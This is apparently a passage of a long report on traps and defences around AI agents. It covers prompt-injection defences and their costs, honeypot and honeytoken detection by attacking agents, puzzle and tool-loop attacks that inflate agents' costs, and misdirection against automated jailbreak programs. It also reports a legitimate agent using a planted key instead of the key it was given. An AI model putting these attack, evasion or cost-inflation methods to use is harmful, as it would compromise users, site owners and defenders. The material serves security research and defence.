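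The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which members of the US House of Representatives introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have allowed more, but neither version passed. It would have let some victims, after notifying the FBI, enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack. It also covered files that report their location after a thief copies them, provided that they did no damage and opened no back door. That provision would have protected a simple tracking device but not Mantis's counterattack.

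### Who would be hit

The strongest ethical objection to striking back is that the machine or account behind an attack may belong to someone innocent. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers take over other people's exposed AI services and use them to run agents against further targets, without the owners' knowledge. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the claim is plausible because criminals have long routed attacks through hijacked computers. A defender who wiped the machine could destroy another victim's files, and a key the defender captured might have been stolen from someone else.

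Even a correctly identified operator may not have intended the attack. The researcher whose copy of ARTEX broke into WorkOS had not chosen that target, and OpenAI had not intended its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to realise that its agents were responsible. A destructive counterattack in that time could have damaged the systems of the company that held the records needed to understand the attack. If a trap had identified the model, Hugging Face might have known whom to contact.

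A counterattack can also hit harmless visitors. The hidden text on the personal website in April mainly reached programs that collect pages for search engines and AI companies. It contained only a request for a name, but an instruction to run damaging code would have reached the same programs. Mantis lowers this risk by striking back only after a visitor has exploited a decoy, but that doesn't protect a tester hired by the company, who would exploit the decoy just as a criminal would.

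## How agents avoid traps and what caution costs them

Developers can train an agent's model to distrust planted text, filter what the agent reads, restrict what it can do, or make it ask before acting. Each of these protections can also interfere with legitimate work. Too much caution can hinder attacking agents as well, because one that treats every machine as a decoy will never break into a real one.

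*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ten defences protect users' agents and how much they hinder ordinary work. The researchers added the defences one at a time to agents that handled banking, workplace messages and travel bookings, and counted how many ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. They then attacked the agents in two ways. The first attack used a fixed text from an older benchmark, AgentDojo. In the second, which was adaptive, a language model wrote a planted instruction, received only a count of how many times it had worked, and tried again, up to six times for each target.

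The table covers eight of the defences on an older and a newer model. An attack worked if the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: adaptive attacks that worked | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: adaptive attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| Reminder of the user's request | 68.4% | 40.4% | 80.7% | 2.1% |
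| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 47.4% | 15.4% | 50.9% | 2.8% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 4.6% |
| Progent (narrow permissions) | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT (plan fixed in advance) | 49.1% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL (isolation) | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| ROPE (checks on where values come from) | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |

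With only 57 ordinary tasks, one task changes a completion rate by almost two percentage points, so small differences mean little. Four of the six researchers also developed ROPE, which does well in these tests.

### Training and reminders

Training a model to put the user's instructions first adds nothing to the harness, so it doesn't slow the agent down. Tests without an added defence give some indirect evidence that this training works. Adaptive attacks worked far less often on GPT-5.4-mini than on GPT-4o-mini, and the newer model also completed more tasks. Attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.8 per cent of cases and against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 34.7 per cent. The models differ in many other ways, so training against planted instructions may account for only part of these gaps.

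Such training can also make a model less capable. *PromptArmor* (2025), a paper on a filter with the same name as the security firm, excluded a training method called SecAlign from its comparison. Models trained that way completed few AgentDojo tasks even without attacks, largely because they had become generally worse at following instructions.

The harness can easily repeat the user's request alongside the untrusted text as a reminder. This did little for GPT-4o-mini, but it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4-mini to 2.1 per cent without reducing the number of completed tasks. CaMeL stopped about as many attacks on the same model, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The reminder might fail against a stronger attacker, though. Ma and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who knew how each defence worked, some with help from human experts, beat many training,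 prompting and filtering defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

### Filters on incoming text

A filter inspects each page or email before the agent reads it and removes anything that resembles a planted instruction. Ma and colleagues found that one filter, PIGuard, stopped the fixed attack every time on all five models they tested, but 28.0 per cent of adaptive attacks got past it on GPT-4o-mini. On the same model, another filter, DataFilter, failed 12.6 per cent of the time against the fixed attack and 33.4 per cent of the time against adaptive attacks.

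The adaptive attacks often succeeded by looking like ordinary data, especially when the user's request was vague. A request to change an address to a stated new one specifies the whole action, but when a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the actions depend on what is on the page. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks worked in 17.3 per cent of cases when the user had specified everything and 54.2 per cent when the user had left the action open. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the explanation is plausible because a planted to-do item looks much like a genuine one.

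Filters also remove material the agent needs. The PIGuard filter cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate by about a third. On a second set of 60 tasks that were more open-ended and covered coding, shopping and everyday errands, the agent completed 28 without a defence and one with ProtectAI's filter.

The effect on computation is mixed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured a filter that rewrites the results of an agent's tools. On the median task, it roughly halved the amount of text the models read, but the models wrote 2.67 times as much.

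### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL limits what planted instructions can do instead of trying to recognise them. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill. Before seeing the bill, a model writes a short program to open the file, find the amount and payee, and make the payment. The bill can supply those values but can't add a step to the program. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from, so it can block a payment to an account number that a stranger supplied.

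Across the five models, adaptive attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8 per cent of the time, and rewording the planted text made almost no difference. The few successes were all in the travel tasks, possibly because a false hotel review can change the agent's recommendation without changing any of its actions.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 89.5 per cent of its tasks without CaMeL, but only 38.6 per cent with it. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections*, CaMeL also needs 2.82 times as much input and 2.73 times as much output on the median task, which makes it slower and more expensive.

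Part of the difficulty is that CaMeL has to plan before it sees any data, so it must know a file's format in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can open the file and work out how to read it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, the agents could complete a reasonable share of tasks only after the researchers had described the format of every tool's output. The researchers consider this a modest, one-time job. Better descriptions don't help with the to-do list, because the agent can't plan its actions until it has read the items.

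ROPE applies a narrower rule, which permits a sensitive action only if the important values, such as the payee, trace back to the user. With GPT-4o-mini, it let through a few more attacks than CaMeL but completed more than twice as many tasks.

### Narrow permissions

A harness can also limit an agent to the tools its task requires. Progent sets these limits based on the user's request and updates them during the task. An agent asked to summarise messages can read them but not send any, so a planted order to send one fails even if the model obeys it. On GPT-4o-mini, Progent cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 52.4 to 7.7 per cent, and the agent completed only two fewer tasks.

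An attacker can still misuse the tools that the policy allows, for example by tricking an agent that may pay bills into paying the wrong person. Permissions also have to cover indirect routes, such as the shared cache that exposed Cline's publishing tokens. Strix's sandbox blocked such a route in the AgentTrap experiment by keeping the API key out of reach of the agent's tools.

Narrow permissions work best when the harness can predict what the agent will need. With Progent, GPT-4o-mini completed only four of 60 open-ended tasks, compared with 28 without it, and 12.7 per cent of adaptive attacks still worked. The agent completed 26 with ROPE.

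### Asking the user

Human confirmation lets a person approve or reject a payment, deletion or other step that is hard to undo. It can stop an attack that has already fooled the model, but only if the person notices something wrong. Zscaler's fake documentation site presented a $3 key as the fix for an installation error, and a programmer who wanted the code to run might well have approved the purchase.

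Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, but asking the user for confirmation was not one of them. OpenAI's test of agents in office applications gives a rough idea of how much this helps. A policy on when to seek approval more than halved unintended outcomes for GPT-5.6 Sol but made little difference for GPT-6 Astra. The test used ambiguous tasks, so it doesn't show how often a user would catch a deliberate trap.

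Every request for approval makes the agent wait, so an agent working overnight may stop until morning. Asking questions can also create a new weakness. Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sehwag and colleagues in which agents became much easier to hijack when they paused to clarify an ambiguous request.

Users can avoid some of these questions by giving more precise instructions at the start. On the open-ended tasks, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini without a defence worked 26.1 per cent of the time when the user had specified everything and 81.6 per cent when the user had left the action open. The tasks differed in other ways, so precision may not explain the whole gap. Giving precise instructions also defeats some of the purpose of using an agent, since the user has to make more of the decisions.

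### A legitimate agent that took the bait

None of these protections is designed to stop a user's agent from triggering a defender's trap by accident. In one run of *Optional Traps*, an agent on a legitimate task had the correct key in its instructions, but it found a planted key that looked like a leak and used that one. The defence then cut off its access. In another run, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the planted key and did not use it.

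Two runs are too few to show how often this happens, but they undermine the usual assumption that only an intruder touches a decoy. A company that gives agents access to its systems can treat the use of a honeytoken as a strong warning, but not as proof. *Optional Traps* recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block in its experiment.

### An attacking agent with a guide to honeypots

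*Rouxii* tested whether expert guidance helps an attacking agent recognise decoy systems (honeypots). The researchers built two versions of the agent that differed only in their prompts. The guided version's prompt listed the known signs of a honeypot, explained each one, and gave a rule for reaching a verdict. The researchers ran both versions with three openly available models in eleven network configurations, which combined honeypots with a real remote-login service. They also ran two other attacking agents, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, and collected 1,544 attack reports in all.

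The unguided version identified 189 of 1,008 honeypots (19 per cent), and the guided version identified 979 (97 per cent). The guidance helped most with fake industrial equipment, where it raised the rate from 11 to 97 per cent. Both versions encountered at least one known sign of a honeypot in nearly every case, so the unguided version usually failed to recognise evidence it already had.

The 97 per cent figure measures how well models apply a rule written for the well-known open-source honeypots in the test. It doesn't show that they could recognise a new kind of decoy. Against AgentSnare, which generates its server as it goes along, the same agent spent at least as much of its effort on the decoy as an ordinary agent did. But *SoK* (2025), a review of research on honeypots and language models, finds that established detection methods still work on decoys that use a language model to write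 their replies.

False alarms also matter, because an agent that mistakes real machines for decoys misses targets. The guided agent wrongly flagged the real login service in 1 of 142 cases (0.7 per cent), and the unguided agent in 7 (4.9 per cent). PentestGPT and HackingBuddy were wrong in about 19 per cent of the cases where they reached a verdict. The guidance therefore improved the agent's judgement rather than simply making it more suspicious. The researchers had no real industrial equipment to test, so the false-alarm rate for such equipment is unknown.

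When decoys are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that a large share of the flagged machines are real. Suppose ten of a network's 1,000 machines are decoys. If both agents' rates held, the guided agent would flag all or nearly all of the decoys and about seven real machines, while PentestGPT would flag one decoy and about 186 real machines. If PentestGPT then avoided everything it had flagged, it would lose almost a fifth of its targets and still run into nine decoys.

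### Naming a trap and attacking it anyway

An agent may also recognise a trap and attack it anyway. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) is Horizon3's summary of a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton, who gave 21 models a questionnaire designed for human hackers. Each of its 174 questions showed a snapshot, such as a list of files or a web server's log. The model marked the lines it would attack and those it classed as traps.

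When a model mentioned a suspected trap in its reasoning, it marked the trap for attack 73.4 per cent of the time and correctly avoided it only 20 per cent of the time. Across all 21 models, how often a model mentioned traps had almost no correlation with how often it fell for them (0.08). Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98 per cent of its reasoning and fell for 73 per cent of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in 10 per cent and fell for 68 per cent.

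The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. Horizon3 prints four examples of models' reasoning, and only two show a model attacking something it suspected. In one of those, the model calls a password file an obvious honeypot and marks it for attack anyway. In the other two examples, the models don't suspect the trap they attack. Opus 4.8 concludes that nothing looks like bait, and Kimi K2.5 correctly identifies two decoys but then attacks a different trap that it takes for a real server. If the 73.4 per cent includes cases like Kimi's, it overstates how often models knowingly attack a trap.

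The models also risked nothing by marking a line, whereas touching a decoy in a real attack could end the operation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 47 people who answered the questionnaire in an earlier study risked nothing either, and they fell for decoys only 37 per cent of the time. A model may simply list every possible opening when asked what it would attack.

Models may act differently during a live attack than they did on the questionnaire. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that the questionnaire gave them a single turn, with no tools or memory. It contrasts this with a Tracebit experiment that ran ten models in a working cloud account. Just telling those agents that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success, including Claude Opus 4.7's.

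Rouxii's results point the same way. When the researchers told the agents that honeypots were present, the guided version decided to avoid 40.1 per cent of the targets it had planned to attack, and the unguided version 23.0 per cent. These figures don't separate honeypots from real machines, so we can't tell how much of the caution was justified.

### When a check is worth the time

An agent has to check some of what it sees to avoid traps, but it will get little done if it checks everything. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* treats this as a question of how an attacking agent should spend a limited budget. Its proposed agent screens machines before connecting to them, ranks the ones that remain, and stops working on a machine if it later sees signs of deception.

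A simple calculation shows when screening pays. Let *d* be the share of machines that are decoys, *h* the share of decoys that a check catches, and *f* the share of real machines that it wrongly flags. The agent loses time *L* in a decoy, gains the equivalent of time *V* from a real machine, and spends time *c* on each check. If the agent avoids every machine it flags, checking pays when

*d* × *h* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *d*) × *f* × *V*.

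Suppose one machine in ten is a decoy, a check takes two minutes, and both *L* and *V* are an hour. At the guided agent's rates, a check saves an average of 5.8 minutes and loses 2.4. If the agent's false-alarm rate rose to 19 per cent, a check would lose about 12 minutes, and the agent would do better to attack without checking. Checking would still be worthwhile at that rate if one decoy could end the whole operation, because *L* would then be much larger than an hour.

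A user's agent meets hostile material much less often. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on one page in 124,000. At that rate, a filter that costs a tenth of a cent per page would cost $124 for every such page it inspected, and most of those pages would do no harm. Checking payments and deletions is easier to justify, because agents make fewer of them and each mistake can do serious damage. A false alarm there also means only that the user has to answer a question, whereas a filter that removes a necessary paragraph can ruin the whole task.

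### Traps that still work once known

Planted instructions are much less effective once developers know about them. *Say Shibboleth* notes that companies increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist them. This protects users' agents but also weakens older defensive traps such as Mantis. An attacker can filter out a published refusal trigger and teach an agent to recognize a common honeypot program. A false statement also loses its effect if the agent can check it against an independent source.

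A honeytoken is harder to defeat, because even an attacker who understands the technique can't test a convincing fake password without raising the alarm. Its placement also matters. In *Optional Traps*, an attacking agent used a fake key in 19 of 20 sessions when the fake replaced the real key on a page the agent had been told about. In an earlier trial with a different model, the agent ignored decoys beside a real leak.

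Knowing that decoys exist can itself slow an attacker down. *Rouxii* cites a study of 130 professional testers in which those who had heard that deception might be present made less progress, even when they couldn't identify the decoys. Tracebit's agents also did worse when warned. Companies can therefore benefit from announcing that they use decoys, as long as they don't reveal where the decoys are.

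An agent may still spot a poorly made honeytoken without using it. Tracebit, which sells decoys, warns that agents can examine large amounts of data and quickly find decoys that don't match their surroundings. It calls agents that carry out attacks an "existential threat" to a company like itself.

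## How much traps slow agents down

A trap can waste two of an agent's tool calls or its entire task, so "slower" can mean four things. The agent may need more steps to finish the same task. The task may cost more, because providers charge for the text a model reads and writes. The agent may run out of time or tool calls and so finish fewer tasks. Or it may halt until somebody restarts it.

A trap can cause one of these effects without the others. A puzzle hidden in a document can multiply the cost of a task that the agent still completes correctly. A refusal trigger can end an attack after a few steps, before it has cost much.

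### Link mazes and proof-of-work gates

Many website owners want to keep out crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, often to train language models. Nepenthes, a free program, generates endless pages that link only to more generated pages, and sends each one slowly. AI Labyrinth is a similar maze from Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites. According to Cloudflare, its pages look real but contain none of the protected site's content, so a crawler that follows the links wastes computing resources. The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers* reports that any customer, including those on free plans, can turn the maze on, and that it then activates when it detects suspicious bots.

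Cloudflare also uses the maze to identify bots, reasoning that no person would go four links deep into generated nonsense. It prefers the maze to blocking because a blocked crawler's operator learns that the site has detected the crawler, and then the operator tries another approach.

How much time a maze wastes depends on the crawler. A crawler limited to 1,000 pages per site can waste at most 1,000 downloads there. Agents should usually waste fewer, because they choose links that seem useful for the task. An agent buying printer ink has no reason to read generated pages about unrelated subjects. Mantis, the tarpit with endless folders, drew agents in by planting a claim that the data they wanted was inside.

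A proof-of-work gate makes each visitor solve a small computing problem before the site sends the page. Typically, the site sends a random string, and the visitor's browser has to search by trial and error for a number that, combined with the string, produces a scrambled code starting with several zeros. Getting four zeros in base 16 takes an average of 16⁴, or about 65,500, attempts. The site needs only one calculation to check the answer.

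At a million attempts a second, the problem takes about 0.07 seconds, a negligible delay for an agent that needs several seconds to choose each action. A crawler that solved it for each of a million pages would need about 18 hours of extra processor time, but almost none if the site let it back in after one solution. But a simple harness that downloads pages without running the code in them can't solve the problem, so its agent never gets the page.

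### Puzzles that multiply the bill

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for this text but often hide it from users. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) exploited this by placing a long but harmless puzzle in a document the model would consult, along with a pretext for solving it. The most effective puzzles had many small steps that the model could check and redo. A sudoku took 21,080 tokens of reasoning on average, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

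The puzzle made OpenAI's o1 model use 46 times as many reasoning tokens on one set of factual questions and 13 times as many on another. It added roughly 7,000 tokens per question in both cases. The multiplier was larger for the first set because its questions normally needed only 160 reasoning tokens, compared with 570 for the second. The model's answers were as accurate as before, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

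A later version of the paper also tests coding agents. The researchers put a puzzle in a skill file, a file of instructions for a particular kind of task. Reasoning rose to 2.8 times its normal length with Claude Code, 4.3 times with OpenAI's Codex and 12.7 times with the open-source agent OpenCode. (The abstract gives a maximum of 17 times, but the detailed results and the conclusion give 12.7.) All the resulting programs passed their tests. The reasoning figure understates the extra work Claude Code did, because its other output also roughly quadrupled. Agents wrote extra files to work on the puzzle.

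Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, Claude 3.7 wrote about 1,700 tokens of reasoning per question, and Claude Fable 5 wrote about 3,900. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $50 per million tokens for Fable 5, so 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents. To do serious financial damage, an attacker therefore needs a document that many agents read or that one agent reads many times.

Three filters designed to catch planted instructions missed the puzzles. Having another model paraphrase the document worked better, cutting the reasoning from about six times the normal length to at most 1.5 times, though the answers became less accurate. Kumar and colleagues call the defences they tried largely ineffective, which seems to undervalue paraphrasing if the main aim is to control costs.

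An attacker may have room for only a line or two, in a comment for example, which is too short for a good puzzle. In *OTora* (2026), the attacker instead plants a short text that leads the agent to a puzzle on a page the attacker controls. Like OverThink, the attack is meant to leave the agent's answer correct.

### Tools that demand one more call

A model can write only so much in a single reply, which limits how much a puzzle can slow it down. A malicious tool can get around this limit by making the agent call it repeatedly. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the text returned by ordinary tools so that the agent had to complete several stages of a supposed check, writing out a long, pointless sequence at each stage. After the last stage, the tool returned the correct result.

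In the worst case, the attack raised Mistral Large's output from 87 to 57,255 tokens per task, a 658-fold increase. The smallest increase across the six models and two sets of tasks was about 66-fold. Llama 3.3 70B still completed 96.2 per cent of one set of tasks, compared with 98.1 per cent normally. The attack also filled much of the graphics cards' memory, which could slow other users' jobs on the same machines.

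These multipliers come from a simulator and from simple tasks that need one tool. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on a working installation of the OpenClaw agent, with paid accounts. Its malicious skill raised the median amount of text the models read to between 2.74 and 16.40 times normal, depending on the model and the strength of the attack.

One of the two studies counted output and the other counted input. OpenClaw also sends the model lengthy standing instructions and descriptions of installed skills on every call, so a normal task already uses a lot of input. Some agents reduced the trap's effect further by writing a short script to produce the pointless sequence. Dong and colleagues responded with a version that changes part of the sequence at each stage, but they expect a capable agent to adapt its script to that too.

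Repeated calls are expensive partly because the harness sends the model the whole context each time. If every call adds *a* tokens to the context, then over *n* calls the model reads a total of

*a* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens. Ten calls come to 55*a* and twenty to 210*a*, so doubling the number of calls almost quadruples the reading. Discounts for text that a provider has recently processed soften this, and a long set of standing instructions makes the growth closer to proportional.

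A tool can slow an agent down even when the information it returns is accurate. *OverServe* (2026) describes a tool that correctly reports whether background updates have finished. An agent using a Qwen model needed five calls when nothing was changing. When updates kept arriving, it checked the status 36 times and reached its 40-turn limit in every run. In another example, a tool and prompt that the researchers generated for the attack raised the number of calls from five to 42, including 38 status checks. A harness could catch both cases by limiting repeated calls to the same tool. A limit on total spending would also help, though it might leave the task unfinished.

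### Attackers that stop on a false success

Some traps shorten an attack by making it look successful. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) studies programs that try to make a model produce forbidden content. One model writes a request, another scores the reply, and the program uses the score to write a better request. A refusal is easy to recognise, so it gives the attacker reliable feedback.

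Suppose each attempt has a probability *s* of getting past the defence and being recognised as a success. If the defence simply blocks the attacks it detects and the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success approaches certainty as the attempts add up. Now suppose the defence answers detected attacks with harmless text that looks like compliance, and that each attempt has a probability *g* of producing a false success that the scorer accepts. If the attacker has time to check only *K* of the apparent successes, its chance of finding a real one is at most

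1 − (*g* / (*s* + *g*))ᴷ,

however many attempts it makes. With *s* at 5 per cent, blocking lets the attacker succeed 99 per cent of the time within 100 attempts. If *g* is 60 per cent and the attacker checks one result, misdirection holds its chance to about 8 per cent. Checking ten results raises it to 55 per cent, so the protection depends on checking being slow or expensive.

Soosahabi and Namsani tested the idea with three attack programs, each pursuing 50 goals against two models. GPTFuzz succeeded on 20 per cent of the goals against each model when the defence blocked detected attacks. With misdirection, it succeeded on none against one model and 2 per cent against the other. It stopped after about seven attempts instead of 34 to 38, because it had counted a harmless reply as a success. PAIR's success rate fell from 10 per cent to zero, and it stopped in less than half as many attempts.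 AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell to zero from 6 per cent against one model and 16 per cent against the other, but against one of them it ran for almost its full allowance.

The drop for GPTFuzz is convincing, but a drop from three successes in 50 to none could be luck. The programs stopped as soon as their scorer marked a reply as a success. A determined attacker could check the reply and start again. A stricter scorer would accept fewer false successes but might also reject real ones.

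The method doesn't work when the attacker can easily check the result. For example, an agent that finds a password can try it, though a honeytoken covers that case. Misdirection may also confuse honest users if the defence wrongly flags their requests, because they get a misleading answer instead of a clear refusal. Soosahabi and Namsani did not measure how often that would happen.

### One figure from each study

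The table gives one headline figure for each trap and the effect it measures.

| Study | Headline figure | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSnare, by Wang and colleagues | 49.9% of the attacking agent's calls went to the decoy | More steps |
| *OverServe* | 42 calls instead of 5, in one example | More steps |
| Kumar and colleagues | 12.7 times as much reasoning, for the worst-affected coding agent | More money |
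| Zhou and colleagues | Up to 658 times as much output | More money |
| Dong and colleagues | Up to 16.4 times as much input | More money |
| Roh and colleagues | ARTEX compromised 0 of 20 new applications instead of 15 | Fewer finished tasks |
| AgentTrap | Agents exploited the real flaw in 38 of 48 runs instead of 46 | Fewer finished tasks |
| Soosahabi and Namsani | GPTFuzz succeeded on 1 of 100 goals instead of 20 | Fewer finished tasks |
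| Tracebit's refusal trigger | Agents gained administrator access in 5% of runs instead of 57% | A halt |

These figures cannot be meaningfully averaged. Some are multipliers, while others are shares of calls or counts of successful attacks. Several are the worst case in their study, and others cover every run. The baselines also differ greatly. The multiplier of 658 comes from a task that needed only 87 tokens of output, so an attack that wasted more tokens on a longer task could have a much smaller multiplier.

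The figures for resources used come from agents that usually finished their tasks, while the counts of successful attacks leave out the resources each attempt used. None of the main figures is in minutes or hours. A call that reads a short file may take a second, while one that scans a network may take ten minutes, so the share of calls wasted can't be used as the share of time wasted.

The three models below convert traps into delay under simple assumptions. They are illustrations, and none of them describes a measured attack.

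### A model of wasted calls

Suppose a share *d* of an agent's calls goes to traps but the agent still finishes its task. The useful calls make up 1 − *d* of the total, so the task takes

1 / (1 − *d*)

times as many calls. At *d* = 0.5 the number of calls doubles, and at *d* = 0.9 it rises tenfold. Wasting a few more calls therefore matters much more when the agent is already wasting most of them.

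AgentSnare's decoy absorbed about half of the agents' calls, which would double the length of an attack that eventually succeeded. But each agent was limited to 200 calls, which left about 100 for the real application. With the same share of wasted calls, an attack that needed more than about 100 useful calls would fail rather than just take longer.

### A model of restarts

Some traps force an agent to start again, for example by getting it locked out of an account or by filling its context with false information. Suppose such traps strike at random, at an average rate of *m* per hour of work, and the task takes *L* hours. An attempt avoids every trap with probability e^(−*mL*), so the agent hits an average of e^(*mL*) − 1 traps before it finishes. It hits one trap for every 1/*m* hours of work, so the total work averages (e^(*mL*) − 1)/*m* hours. Compared with a run without traps, the task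 takes

(e^(*mL*) − 1) / (*mL*)

times as long. The quantity *mL* is the number of traps that would strike during *L* hours of work, on average.

Saving progress greatly reduces the delay. If the agent divides the task into ten equal parts and saves its work after each one, a trap erases only its work on the current part. The same formula then applies to each part, with *mL*/10 in place of *mL*.

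| Average number of traps in *L* hours (*mL*) | Time taken with no saved progress | Time taken with ten saved parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 times | 1.005 times |
| 1 | 1.7 times | 1.05 times |
| 3 | 6.4 times | 1.17 times |

The last column assumes that the saved work is clean. If the harness saves a context that contains a refusal trigger, the agent will halt again when it resumes. A false entry in the agent's notes can also survive a restart. An operator can limit this risk by saving only finished files and discarding the conversation that produced them, but the agent then has to relearn whatever the files leave out.

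Traps cause little delay when they are rare. At the rate of one planted page in 124,000 that Khodayari and colleagues found, an agent that opened 1,000 random pages would meet an average of 0.008 of them. Even if each one forced a restart, the task would take only 0.4 per cent longer on average. The CaMeL defence makes an agent read 2.8 times as much text on a typical task, so protection can slow an agent far more than the traps themselves. The reason to use protection is to prevent the rare theft or deletion, which the average delay doesn't measure.

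### A model of traps that end the task

An agent can also fail permanently, for example when a defender disables its only account. To estimate the effect of such interference, we need to know how often the agent would have failed without it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined METR's measurements of how AI agents perform on tasks of different lengths. METR measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. An agent's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

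Ord found that a very simple model fitted the results fairly well. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. If its 50 per cent horizon is *h* hours, it completes a task of *t* hours with probability

2^(−*t*/*h*).

The horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 12-hour horizon has a 50 per cent chance of completing a 12-hour task and a 25 per cent chance of completing a 24-hour one.

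An agent with a 50 per cent time horizon of 12 hours has a failure rate of ln 2 / 12, or about 0.058 per task-hour. Adding one fatal trap for every ten task-hours raises the rate by 0.1, to about 0.158. This shortens the horizon to ln 2 / 0.158, or about 4.4 hours, and lowers the chance of completing a 12-hour task from 50 to 15 per cent.

The same traps do much less damage to a weak agent. A one-hour horizon falls only to about 52 minutes, because the agent usually fails through its own mistakes before it meets a trap. An agent that never made a mistake of its own would still have a horizon of only 6.9 hours. Greater skill would lengthen that horizon only if it helped the agent avoid or survive traps.

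The assumption of a constant failure rate is doubtful, however. Ord abandoned it in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a model with an extra parameter, *k*, which is 1 when the failure rate is constant and below 1 when it falls during a task. He estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6 and the same traps, the 12-hour horizon would fall to about 3.6 hours instead of 4.4.

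Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves Hamilton used can't show whether the failure rate falls. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the combined failure rate can appear to fall even if each task's rate is constant. Running an agent several times on the same task helps separate these explanations. If repeated runs nearly always have the same result, differences between tasks account for most of the variation in results.

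Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found evidence against both a constant and a falling rate for five leading models in an older version of the test. This result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in the newer version it also depends on how METR obtained the human task times. The exact figure of 4.4 hours is therefore not very reliable. Traps still hurt long tasks more than short ones in all these models, as long as the traps arrive at a steady rate.

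### Many copies of one agent

An attacker can run several copies of an agent and needs only one to succeed. In the example above, each copy has a 15 per cent chance of completing a 12-hour task among traps. If each copy's result were independent of the others, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be about 80 per cent. The attacker would pay up to ten times as much, and the defender would get more chances to notice an alarm.

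But copies of one model tend to fall for the same traps. Suppose every copy meets the same traps and any trap stops them all. The chance that they meet no trap is about 30 per cent, so ten copies would succeed at most 30 per cent of the time, and adding another 1,000 wouldn't help. This is why a refusal trigger can do more damage than its effect on a single run suggests, and why an attacker would gain more from adding a different model than from adding another copy of the same one.

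How long such a halt lasts depends on the harness. It could last only seconds if the operator has set up a second model to take over. But if the agent stops overnight and nobody notices until morning, the operator could lose eight hours, even though the trap used almost no computing time.

Copies can also warn each other. If 100 copies each wasted 20 calls on the same decoy, they would lose 2,000 calls. If the first copy recognised the decoy and warned the others, the loss could fall to about 20 calls plus the effort of reading the warning. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face already had a message board they could have used for this. Defenders can respond by giving each visitor different decoys or by planting false warnings, as Tracebit did with its fake security report.

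### Professional testers among decoys

Decoys also slow people down. The best-known evidence is the Tularosa Study, in which professional testers spent two days attacking identical copies of a simulated network. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes its four conditions:

| | Not told of possible deception | Told of possible deception |
|---|---|---|
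| **No decoys** | Control group | Warning alone |
| **Decoys present** | Decoys alone | Decoys and warning |

Both the decoys and the warning hindered the testers' progress towards real targets. Testers who believed deception was present were also more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated.

The warning had a drawback for the defender. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) quotes a later analysis of the study, which found that testers set off significantly more decoy alarms when decoys were present and they hadn't been told about them. The testers' condition accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in alarms, a large effect by the usual standards in psychology. A company that announces its decoys may therefore make intruders hesitate more but catch fewer of them than a company that keeps quiet.

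Tracebit and *Rouxii* both found that agents respond to warnings too. Agents don't get tired or frustrated, though decoys can fill up their context. They also work much faster than human testers. If a human tester needs one day of useful work and decoys waste half the total time, the attack takes two days, and the defender gains a day to respond. In Tracebit's earlier study, the best agents took a critical action within 14 minutes on average. Wasting half of such an agent's time would give the defender only another 14 minutes, which is enough for software to disable a stolen account but may not be enough for a person to read the alert.
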